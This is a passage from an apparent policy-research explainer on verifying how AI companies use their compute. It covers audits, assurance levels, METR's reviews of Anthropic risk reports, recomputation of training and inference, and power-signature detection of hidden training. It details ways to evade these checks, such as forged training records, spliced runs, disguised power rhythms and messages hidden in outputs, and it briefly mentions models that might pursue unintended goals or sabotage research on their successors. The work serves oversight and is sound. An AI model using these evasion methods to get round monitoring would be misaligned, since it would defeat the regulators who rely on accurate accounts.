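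They would first place the report in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to a channel with more serious liability, such as a company's financial disclosures. They expect this to prompt a lot of checking inside the company, because the chief executive and the board would want to be very sure they were not signing something false.

An outside auditor would then verify the report. According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the computing it can see follows the claimed allocation and that there is no computing it can't see.

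To look for missing computing, the auditor can begin with the chips instead of the log. Purchase invoices, leases and cloud bills show how many chips Larkfield had, and its account has to add up to the 216 million chip-hours those chips had available. If the logged jobs and verified idle time come to 209 million, Larkfield has to explain a gap equal to 3,240 chips running all quarter. The auditor can also check the log against electricity records, which don't depend on Larkfield's software. If a hall drew close to full power in a week when the log showed a third of its chips idle, Larkfield would have to explain that too. These checks work well for chips that appear in somebody's bills to Larkfield, but they don't detect chips that a different company bought and runs on Larkfield's behalf.

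To check the allocation, an auditor needs access to the company's internal systems. The AI Futures Project lists several degrees of access, from public information alone, to written answers to an auditor's questions, to an employee's access and a permanent place inside the company. It favours auditors who act like privileged employees. At Larkfield, they could pick jobs from the log, open the code and data, follow the links to other jobs and ask the owners what the work was for. They could also interview staff who had no part in preparing the report. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough on their own if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, though it would still prefer auditors inside the company.

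AI systems could read far more of the log than people can. They may also suit confidential work, because an operator can wipe an AI system's memory after the audit, whereas a human auditor would remember what was in the code. Dean and Larsen expect AI to do part of the classification. An auditor would have to independently reclassify a sample, since the company chooses the model and writes its instructions.

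Two of the evasions that most worry Dean and Larsen can happen without an outright lie. A company may benefit from research computing done elsewhere, or its staff may gradually stretch the definition of non-capabilities work, which Dean and Larsen call Goodharting (improving a measured number in ways that defeat its purpose). They want each report to state that the company does neither, so that anyone who stretched the rules would also be making a false statement. The AI Futures Project would add promises not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customers' data. Executives could still lie, and lower-level staff could still conspire without the leadership's knowledge.

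### How large could the error be?

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure. This figure is an estimate based on argument, not measurement, for a system that had not been built.

Sampling would account for only a small part of the error. Suppose the auditor examines 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn in proportion to compute, and finds them all correctly labeled. The auditor can then be 95% confident that less than 10% of that category's compute is mislabeled. In the reallocated example, the category holds 11% of the company's compute, so the possible error is about one percentage point of the total. If mislabeled projects are disguised well enough to fool the auditor half the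 time, the possible error doubles to about two points.

The larger uncertainties lie outside the sample. An auditor who samples jobs from the log learns nothing about jobs that were never logged, or about work done on another company's chips. An overall error as low as 6% therefore requires a nearly complete inventory of chips and auditors who can recognise capabilities research when the company describes it as something else. Neither has been tested against a company that was trying to deceive its auditors.

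It also matters what the 6% is a percentage of. If it means 6% of all compute, Larkfield could misreport 13 million chip-hours a quarter, enough for about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the EU's threshold. A company under a 15% cap could really be using 21% of its compute for capabilities, and by the rough arithmetic above, the delay would shrink from 13 months to about 10. A policy of slowing the whole industry could still work with an error that large, but a rule against one particular training run could not, because the whole run might use less compute than the company could misreport.

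An honest company will count some safety work as capabilities work and vice versa, and these mistakes partly cancel out. Under a cap on capabilities work, a company benefits only from counting capabilities work as safety, so the share it declares tends to be too low. A regulator who wanted to limit the true share to 15% would therefore have to set the limit on the declared share nearer 9%.

### Levels of assurance

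*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for judging such claims. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. As the levels rise, the auditor takes less for granted and examines more of the organisation, until at AAL-4 it can rule out deception large enough to matter.

They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. For the leading companies, they set AAL-2 as a near-term goal, in which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. In January 2026, they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

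This is hard to reconcile with an error of 6% under pressure, since an auditor most needs to rule out deception when computing is capped. Audits of compute accounts may be able to do so sooner than other audits, because chip-hours have to add up, unlike judgements about a model's character. But until someone has tried it, the more cautious assessment deserves more weight. A VCAD at AAL-2 would still be worth having because it would catch careless accounting and make a false report harder to put together, though it could not rule out determined fraud.

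Brundage and colleagues borrow from financial auditing to keep auditors independent. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between AI companies and auditing firms would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. They propose that a nonprofit body oversee the auditors, with the power to revoke accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

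They include compute allocation in the list of what auditors should have access to, along with model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. Particularly sensitive material could be shown to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Findings about compute would lapse quickly, because a company can reassign thousands of chips in an afternoon.

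### What METR could and could not establish

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026. Three of those reviews, none of which audited compute, show what outsiders can learn with different amounts of access.

Anthropic's February report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that there was very little risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest probability that anyone could choose was "<50%". Five people initially chose a higher one. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. These details come from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which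 found the report's evidence inadequate. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the model's record in public use. Among other things, it suggested tracking spending on the various inputs to AI research, which is close to what a VCAD would record.

In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different question, whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals that their makers did not intend. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a redacted version of which was published in August. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate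 for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The October review shows that a few days with the right document can change an outsider's view. The reviewers found that the argument did not fully support its conclusion and that the public version was too favourable. They could not establish whether the internal report was complete, because they had no independent access to the facts. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. An auditor who received only a summary of Larkfield's log would be in the same position, able to find totals that did not add up but unable to detect jobs that had never been recorded.

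METR had much more information in November, when Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. With more access, METR could dispute whether a specific safety threshold had been crossed, which is much closer to what a regulator needs.

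The terms of the reviews also changed. In the spring and in October, Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that none of their conclusions changed during its review of the text. The November review had the same redaction terms as METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that all this falls far short of real oversight. Dario Amodei had compared the evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed, including METR, to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only such authority as Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges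 argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

The reviews are evidence against part of Gyges's argument, since METR published findings that were unwelcome to Anthropic. But Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot end its supervisor's. Anthropic would be most tempted to do so when METR was about to report something serious. A VCAD that supports a binding cap would need auditors whose access comes from law, or from a contract the company cannot cancel on its own.

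### Do all pacing rules need these accounts?

Lifland argues that nearly every rule for pacing AI, other than switching off the chips, depends on verified accounts of compute. Without them, a company could evade almost any such rule by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

If a rule requires companies to get approval before large training runs, the verifier has to know that no unapproved run is under way on some other cluster. Under a deployment lag, a company may use only older models for its own research. The verifier then has to confirm that none of the company's internal jobs uses a newer model, and that the company isn't using one for its research through an outside customer's account. Even a rule that requires monitoring of AI agents fails if the company can turn the monitoring off on hidden chips.

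The argument is sound for part of the account. All these rules need a complete inventory of chips and some way of finding out what any of them is doing, but not all of them need the division between capabilities and safety research. To enforce approval of training runs, for example, a verifier has to tell large training runs from other work, which is much easier than judging a researcher's purpose. The division is the hardest part of a VCAD, and it is necessary mainly for a cap on capabilities research. A government could therefore set up the inventory and the log while experts still argued about the definition.

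Lifland prefers a cap because of what he calls a "software overhang". If a government delays only the large training runs, researchers keep finding better algorithms in small experiments, and the unused improvements accumulate. When the government approves a run, progress may come in a sudden burst, and a rival may have stolen the ideas in the meantime. A cap on research compute slows the experiments as well. A separate proposal from June, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, finds significant downsides in token taxes, bans on new data centers and six-month pauses in training. It similarly recommends a hard limit on the compute that companies put into internal R&D.

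Deployment lags are the main alternative to a cap. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, favours blocking the internal use of new models. In their 2026 post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean judge caps to be about as good or slightly better, but say they could well change their minds. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect later, when each new model would otherwise do much more to speed up the next. A lag also delays the point at which a model could sabotage the research that shapes its successor. Lifland and Dean would ideally combine the two, but would support either one alone if it proved much easier to get adopted.

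Some critics think all of this is premature. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work, so supporters and opponents argue about different policies. Leicht still expects governments to attempt it, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first. This is a reason to test compute accounts soon, before anyone attaches a limit to them.

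The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, objects to slowing AI development before there is clear evidence of danger. In August 2026 it found good support for the claim that companies were automating their research, but much less certainty about how far this would speed up AI or what harm would follow. Faster progress could also bring new medicines and economic growth. IFP would first identify the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company would face incentives to move compute towards customers or safety only if it crossed a threshold. This conditional rule needs the same accounts as a permanent cap, and needs them earlier, because someone has to be measuring before a company reaches the threshold.

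A constant cap also causes most of its delay while models are still relatively weak, as the AI Futures Project admits. The group would rather have the delay later, when the dangers are greater and more capable AI systems could help with safety research. In principle it prefers a limit on assessed risk, which would let a company go faster when it had strong evidence of safety. But such a limit depends on the assessors' judgement, and companies would press them hard. A government could also use it to punish a company it disliked. A cap set as a percentage of chip-hours is harder to influence or misuse in these ways, which is a large part of its appeal.

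The last objection is that when a limit ends, a large amount of compute could quickly go into capabilities work. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this criticism of a different AI Futures Project plan, in which the United States and China would agree to hold back software progress while both built up huge amounts of compute. If the agreement collapsed, all that compute would be available at once to drive an intelligence explosion. A domestic cap has a milder form of the same problem. The company in Dean and Larsen's example would have moved 46% of its compute out of capabilities work, and it could move those chips back within days. If it reported every two weeks, the change might not show up until the work had been running that long.

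## How can a verifier test whether a declared workload was really run?

The checks described so far rely mostly on records, and a developer can log work it never ran. Suppose Larkfield's log shows 37,000 chips spending the whole quarter training a harmless language model. A verifier can use invoices and electricity bills to confirm that the chips existed and were busy, but will learn little from them about what the chips computed. The most direct test is recomputation, in which the verifier reruns a random sample of the declared work and checks whether it gives the declared result. This method can already match some models' inference calculations bit for bit, but the best evidence that it works for training comes from models far smaller than the leading ones.

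### Recomputing a training run

At each training step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how the weights should change to reduce the model's errors, and adjust the weights slightly. Developers routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during a large run.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that governments use these checkpoints to verify rules on large training runs. The developer would keep a training transcript, which contains the code and settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and the checkpoints. Shavit adapted the idea from "proof of learning", a 2021 method that lets a model's owner prove having trained it. For Larkfield, the test would go as follows:

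1. Before training starts, Larkfield commits to its code, settings and data order by sending the verifier their hashes.
2. During the run, it saves checkpoints at regular intervals and commits to each one.
3. After the run, the verifier picks random segments, each stretching from one checkpoint to the next, and Larkfield hands over the records for them.
4. The verifier confirms that the records match the hashes, loads the first checkpoint of each segment, trains on the same data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

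Many training methods keep running averages of past adjustments, known as the optimizer state. A checkpoint has to store these along with the weights, because a rerun that started without them would soon diverge from the original. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training in this way, therefore includes any optimizer state in the commitments.

Rerunning the whole workload would be more thorough, but it would take as much computing as the original run. A government that did this for every developer would need as many chips as all the developers combined. Tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic would also make two full runs drift apart, but these differences have little time to build up in a short rerun from a checkpoint.

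The verifier needs the developer's code and data for the rerun, so Shavit proposes carrying it out on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a similar arrangement between states, but calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

### Faithfulness and uniqueness

A developer may be able to construct a record that matches without having done the declared work, so a matching result is not enough. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore ask for two properties. Baker and colleagues extend these from training to other workloads. A declaration is faithful if running the declared workload gives the declared result. It is unique if nobody could feasibly produce a faithful declaration except by running that workload.

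Rerunning segments tests faithfulness, but uniqueness depends on rules about how the developer may train. Without such rules, Larkfield could secretly train a model on forbidden data, declare the finished weights as the "random" starting point of a new run, and add a little harmless training. Every segment of the new run would then match when the verifier reran it.

Choi and colleagues prevent this by taking the starting weights and the data order from a public random-number generator. The generator's seed, the number that determines its output, comes from the data:

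s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the pieces of training data, ∘ joins strings end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks so it can run several experiments on the same data. Changing a single bit of the data changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the whole data order. The developer can't design data that push the model towards a chosen result, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when the model trains on each piece.

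Random sampling is unlikely to catch other forgeries because they contain very few false segments. A developer might splice the end of one run onto the beginning of another, so that only the segment at the join is false. If the verifier reran 30 segments out of 1,000, it would miss the join 97% of the time. Choi and colleagues therefore add tests that take so little computing that the verifier can apply them to every segment. One checks for sudden jumps in the weights. Another checks whether each checkpoint fits the data from the segment before it better than other data, as a model briefly does after training on it.

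They tried this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, using 18 checkpoints. Both tests detected a spliced record, and the second also detected fake checkpoints the researchers had made by blending two real ones. Checking 1% of the data in every segment would add about 1.3% to the computation needed for the training run, not counting any reruns of segments.

Compute accounting makes uniqueness easier to achieve. Shavit worried that a developer might use twice the compute a forbidden run needs, half for the training and half to construct a convincing record of something else. But if the verifier knows how many chip-hours Larkfield had, and Larkfield has to explain nearly all of them, the 80 million hours declared for training must cover both the secret run and the forgery. If the secret run took 70 million, only 10 million remain for the forgery. The tests then only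 have to catch forgeries that take less compute than honest training.

That problem is easier, but still hard. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck* that researchers have forged records that passed the original proof-of-learning test, using less computing than honest training would take. The seed rule and the tests that need little computing counter the attacks published by 2023, but Choi and colleagues do not claim to have proved that no others exist. Compute accounting also stops helping if Larkfield can prepare the forgery on chips the verifier doesn't know about. According to Shavit, the verifier has one advantage because the developer has to commit to its record before it knows which tests it will face. The verifier can keep some of those tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

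### How many samples are enough

The formula given earlier for hashed network traffic works for any committed records. If a share f of them is false, n random draws all miss the false ones with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so

detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, so the developer would still pass about one time in twenty. To keep the chance at 95% when a fraction f of the records is false, the verifier needs about 3/f samples, which means 30 if a tenth of the records are false and 3,000 if one in a thousand is. The 95% is the chance of catching a developer with that fraction of false records, not the probability that a developer who passes is honest.

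The formula assumes that the developer cannot predict which records will be sampled. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking inference on machines run by strangers, generates the random numbers for its samples only after everyone has posted their commitments. The formula also assumes that a false record always fails when the verifier reruns it. If false records passed half the time, a verifier checking 300 samples would catch at least one only 78% of the time.

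As with the traffic records, sampling works best when every record covers the same amount of computing, as training segments of equal length do. If a log mixes ten-minute experiments with month-long training runs, a verifier would have to split the long jobs into pieces or sample them more often.

Sampling works better for enforcing a rule about large training runs than a rule about every detail of a run. For Larkfield, 1% of the declared run is 800,000 chip-hours, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eighth of the EU's threshold. But a developer can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers, with only a few pieces of data, which 300 samples would probably miss.

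The computing needed for verification depends on how often the developer saves checkpoints. If Larkfield saves 1,000 checkpoints, rerunning each segment takes 80,000 chip-hours, and rerunning 300 takes 30% as much computing as the original run. With 100,000 checkpoints, rerunning 300 segments takes only 0.3% as much. Shavit expected developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than 20%, which favors frequent checkpoints, but 100,000 checkpoints of 10 terabytes each would take up a million terabytes of storage.

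Nguyen and colleagues reduce the storage by having the developer commit to a batch of checkpoints with a single hash, learn which segments the verifier has drawn, and delete the rest. In their tests this cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But the developer learns some of the draws during the run, and Nguyen and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the draws stay hidden until the developer has committed to the whole run.

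They also tested sampling on 2,700 training runs of three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The share of fabricated runs they caught roughly matched the formula's prediction, and rerunning the sampled segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. But the full system needed 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as training the network again, mostly because the verifier also trained a reference model. That model supplied statistics for a second test and helped to set the tolerance for the reruns.

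At Larkfield's scale, such a method would use at least 120 million chip-hours, so a verifier would have to set its tolerance using a much shorter one. The verifier would lose little by dropping the statistical test, since rerunning segments provided most of the accuracy against the attacks the researchers tried. The test could not distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that copied genuine statistics.

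*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey of the field, says that checkpoint reruns take little computation but give only statistical guarantees. Zero-knowledge proofs give cryptographic guarantees but require much more computation.

### Recomputing inference

To test inference, the verifier reruns a random sample of logged requests on the model the developer committed to. It needs the prompt, the answer and the random seed the software used to choose among likely tokens. Baker and colleagues suggest that any model used for large-scale inference should also have a declared training history. The weights in Larkfield's inference test would then have to match the last checkpoint of a training run it had declared.

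Inference is much easier to sample than training because each request is small and independent of the others. Checking an answer is also faster than generating it. A model generates an answer one token at a time, but a verifier who already has the answer can feed it all through the model at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is often three to five times as fast.

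*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would take 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. One H100 could do this in under three hours at the speed assumed earlier.

Some other scientific workloads can be checked the same way. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning a physics simulation between two saved states, or repeating the analysis of a few drug designs from a long list.

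### Why identical runs can differ

A GPU can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, which is a problem for both kinds of test. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. For example, if a chip that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

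A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units. The way it combines the results affects rounding, and depends on the chip model, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). On a busy server, the batch size changes constantly. A rounding difference can make the model choose a different likely token, after which the rest of the answer may also differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical runs of one large model produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely token. In training, each small difference carries over into the next step.

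Results can differ even when the developer is honest, so the verifier has to accept approximate matches. A dishonest developer can exploit this tolerance. Cankaya warns that such a developer could hide messages in a model's outputs, or conceal changes to the software and extra requests that never appear in the log.

Most of this variation is not truly random. Cankaya ran models repeatedly on rented Nvidia GPUs with ordinary software and got bit-for-bit identical outputs whenever the chip model, software, batch size and division of work among chips stayed the same. The exceptions occurred only in some models whose weights had been compressed to integers, and came from routines that add partial sums in whatever order they arrive.

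### Allowing for differences

One solution is to measure how much honest runs differ and accept anything within that range. Karvonen and colleagues do this for inference. When the developer and the verifier use the same random seed, more than 98% of tokens match. The verifier scores each mismatch based on how much higher its copy of the model rated a different token, then averages the scores over many tokens.

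Using 300 tokens of output, the test almost perfectly distinguished the declared model from a copy with weights compressed to 4 bits. A second version, which compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, needed only two tokens. The fingerprints show that the declared model processed the text, but not that it wrote it, because a developer could produce valid fingerprints by running the model over text from any source.

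The tests become less sensitive when the verifier has to accept results from several kinds of chip, because honest runs then vary more. For one of the three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the basic test could no longer reliably detect a small change in temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. It could detect the change when the verifier used the same chips and software as the developer. Larger changes, such as 4-bit compression, remained detectable in every setup.

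For training, Choi and colleagues compare the verifier's final weights with the declared ones and divide the gap by how far the weights moved during the segment:

error = ‖W′ − W‖ ÷ ½(‖W′ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W is the declared checkpoint at the end, and W′ is the verifier's result. The vertical bars denote distance. Dividing by how far the weights moved matters because a gap that is trivial early in training, when the weights change quickly, could be suspicious near the end. In the GPT-2 experiments, this measure could distinguish honest reruns from a segment where the researchers had secretly added 5% computer code to the training data. The method does not reliably catch a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, because the verifier might not rerun those segments.

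### Getting exactly the same result

The alternative is to remove the differences, so that a single wrong bit fails the check. This used to slow models down considerably. Cankaya reports that in 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab used special routines to make a model's outputs independent of batch size, but lost about 20% of throughput. In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described similar routines for its V4 model and reported minimal overhead.

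Cankaya's own method requires no changes to the developer's software. The developer records the chip model, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each pass through the model. Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. The verifier can then repeat the calculation on the same kind of chip or in software that imitates the chip.

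Cankaya built such an imitation for four Nvidia chips and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. In the most complicated part of the calculation, all 71 million intermediate values matched the real chip's. Checking 3,200 ordinary requests a day this way would take at least 30 server processors. Checking 32,000 very long requests a day would take at least 2,750, which is still few compared with the size of a cluster like Larkfield's. The imitation does not yet cover the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use, in which each token passes through only part of the network, though Cankaya expects it to extend to these models.

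When a verifier requires an exact match, rounding differences can also reveal undeclared work. If Larkfield secretly added a customer's request to a batch, the change in batch size would often alter the last digits of the other answers. The special routines remove this evidence because their results don't depend on batch size, so a regulator might prefer the ordinary software.

Exact matching is harder in training because the step that calculates changes to the weights more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, and because many chips have to combine their results over a network. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, nevertheless trained a 1.61-billion-parameter language model so that anyone can repeat any step bit for bit on a single machine with an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor. They fixed the order of every sum and the rules for rounding, which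 made the computation somewhat slower. They also made the data order independent of the number of chips, so that one machine can repeat a step that a whole cluster performed.

They criticise sampling for missing small changes such as backdoors, and propose that many volunteers check individual steps until they have covered the whole run. This approach suits OPEN-1B because Gensyn, the company behind it, has published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Larkfield would not publish any of these, but it could still use the same arithmetic to let one verifier test a sample exactly.

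There is some evidence that workloads can be reproduced exactly at larger scale. Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, using Google's own TPU chips. But such a system repeats its results only on the same hardware, so the verifier would need TPUs too. Even then, memory errors can occur. Studies that Baker and colleagues cite found up to about thirty per billion hours of a device's operation, rare enough for the verifier to repeat any calculation that fails.

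Exact arithmetic does not solve the problem of verifying reinforcement learning. The model often learns from its own attempts at a task, so the data don't exist until the run is under way. The developer can't commit to the data order in advance, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply. The verifier can still rerun a segment from the recorded attempts, and it can check the attempts as it would check any other inference. These checks test faithfulness, but they leave the developer more room to choose data that lead to the result it wants. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the developer did not generate the data in a way that makes forgery easier, but nobody has shown how well this works.

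### What a successful rerun leaves open

A mislabeled program can still pass the test. Code that Larkfield calls training might copy precomputed weights out of the "data", and it would do so again when the verifier ran it. A person or an AI system therefore has to read the code. Baker and colleagues would also require developers to write training code in a standard form, with separate parts for calculating the model's errors and for updating the weights, so that unusual behavior is harder to hide.

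The developer may also exaggerate how much computing a genuine job needed. If Larkfield declared 80 million chip-hours for a training run that took 60 million, it could use the other 20 million to perform 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of other work, nearly three times the EU's threshold. The weights would still match, but timing the sampled segments on similar chips would reveal the exaggeration unless Larkfield had padded its code with useless calculations. Baker and colleagues think padding is harder to catch than duplicate jobs. They would look for it by analysing the code and checking whether the model is as capable as its declared compute would predict.

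A rerun also cannot show why Larkfield did the work, so the auditors would still have to decide whether a project counted as safety or capabilities research. A match does not show that the work was legal either, though it does give the verifier the right model to test.

All the samples come from the list Larkfield supplied, so Larkfield could pass every rerun and still have trained another model in the hours it logged as idle.

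## How would computing that nobody declared be found?

Undeclared computing can run on chips the verifier already knows about, such as the ones Larkfield logged as idle, or on chips the verifier doesn't know exist. A verifier can catch hidden use of known chips by adding up their hours and measuring the electricity they draw. It can find unknown chips only by tracing sales or searching for the buildings that house them. Large sites are hard to hide, but small ones are much easier. Smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of chips to owners who appear in no official record.

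### Adding up the hours

A data center can supply only so many chip-hours, so the verifier can check a developer's account by subtraction:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − declared work − idle time

If the account is honest and complete, no chip-hours are left over. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that this accounting shows how much computing took place but not what kind. The same chip-hours could have gone into one large training run, several small ones or serving customers.

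In practice the remainder is never exactly zero. The verifier can count chips and hours precisely, but it can only estimate how long each declared job should have taken, because chips in a large job spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Baker and colleagues list predicting how efficiently a given workload should run on a given cluster, and how much power it should draw, as an open research problem.

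Suppose the verifier can account for Larkfield's 216 million chip-hours only to within 5%. The unexplained 10.8 million chip-hours equal 5,000 chips running all quarter. At the speed assumed earlier, that is enough for 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, above the EU's threshold.

| Margin of error | Unexplained chip-hours per quarter | Training that fits in a quarter (FLOP) | Training that fits in a year (FLOP) |
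|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 million | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 5% | 10.8 million | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10% | 21.6 million | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

Even a 1% margin would let Larkfield exceed the EU's threshold if it cheated for a year. The margin also has to shrink as companies grow. The 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI could perform about 2.1 × 10²⁸ operations a year. A verifier would have to account for 99.5% of those operations to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold.

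### Listening to the power supply

Physical measurements can reduce the amount of undeclared computing that goes undetected. Electricity records can reveal busy chips that the log lists as idle, but telling forbidden training from permitted inference is harder because both draw a lot of power.

Training makes a cluster's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm, because about once a second the chips finish a burst of calculation and pause to exchange results. The rhythm changes speed as chips heat up or a slow machine holds back the rest. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tracked it with a method borrowed from sonar. In simulations of a meter on a whole facility, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of recordings. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, which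 is a modest requirement, and an inspector could clamp it onto an input cable without having to trust the developer's hardware.

They then tested eight ways of disguising the training. Only one hid most of the five-minute windows, up to 73% of them. A full day of monitoring still caught 87% of the runs that used it, with false alarms on about one in a thousand days of honest use. In a test on a small model, this disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93%. With that overhead, Larkfield's 5% margin would hold the equivalent of only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of ordinary training, which is below the EU's threshold. Accounting and power monitoring therefore work better together than either does alone.

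However, all the power data were simulated. The method detects any steady rhythm, so other software with a similar cycle would also trigger it. The training run drew 90% of the AI power in the main tests and at least 20% in every test. A run small enough to fit within a 5% margin would produce a much fainter signal.

Sensors closer to the chips pick up more detail. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a current probe clamped around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU to record 17 models during inference and three kinds of training, along with 25 non-AI workloads. According to Kimpson and colleagues, this approach distinguishes training from other work with 97% accuracy, though some disguises still defeat it. Any detector that learns from examples of forbidden work may miss a disguise that was not among them.

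The detector that Kimpson built in November 2026 avoids this problem because it raises an alarm at anything unlike permitted work. Kimpson fitted it only to idle time and inference, and made the 23.4 hours of recordings with a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current from outside the wire. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of prohibited training, disguised or not. When run as a continuous monitor, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

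The detector depends on an accurate reference recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the declared idle time, an obvious failure. A corrupt recording is more dangerous. If the developer trains a model while the verifier is making the recording, the detector can learn to treat training as permitted, and may later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. The verifier therefore has to control the recording, for example by building it from jobs that it has rerun itself.

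One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one GPU, but at the same rate on each of Larkfield's 100,000 chips, the verifier would receive about 11,000 alarms an hour, or three a second. The true hourly figure could easily be anywhere from 300 to 63,000, because the estimate rests on a single alarm. To get down to ten a day, the detector would have to raise false alarms about 27,000 times less often.

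Combining evidence from many chips could provide much of that improvement. A hidden run that filled the 5% margin would occupy 5,000 chips all quarter, so the verifier could ignore brief alarms on single chips and act only when alarms persisted on hundreds of chips at once. This would fail if false alarms also came in groups, for instance after a software update that changed every chip's current at the same time. The verifier could also put sensors on a random sample of 60 chips. If the developer could not steer the hidden run away from them, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 5,000 chips. It would raise about seven false alarms an hour.

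Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, could provide another check on known machines. But neither taps nor meters help find chips in a building the verifier doesn't know about.

### Tracing chips from the factory

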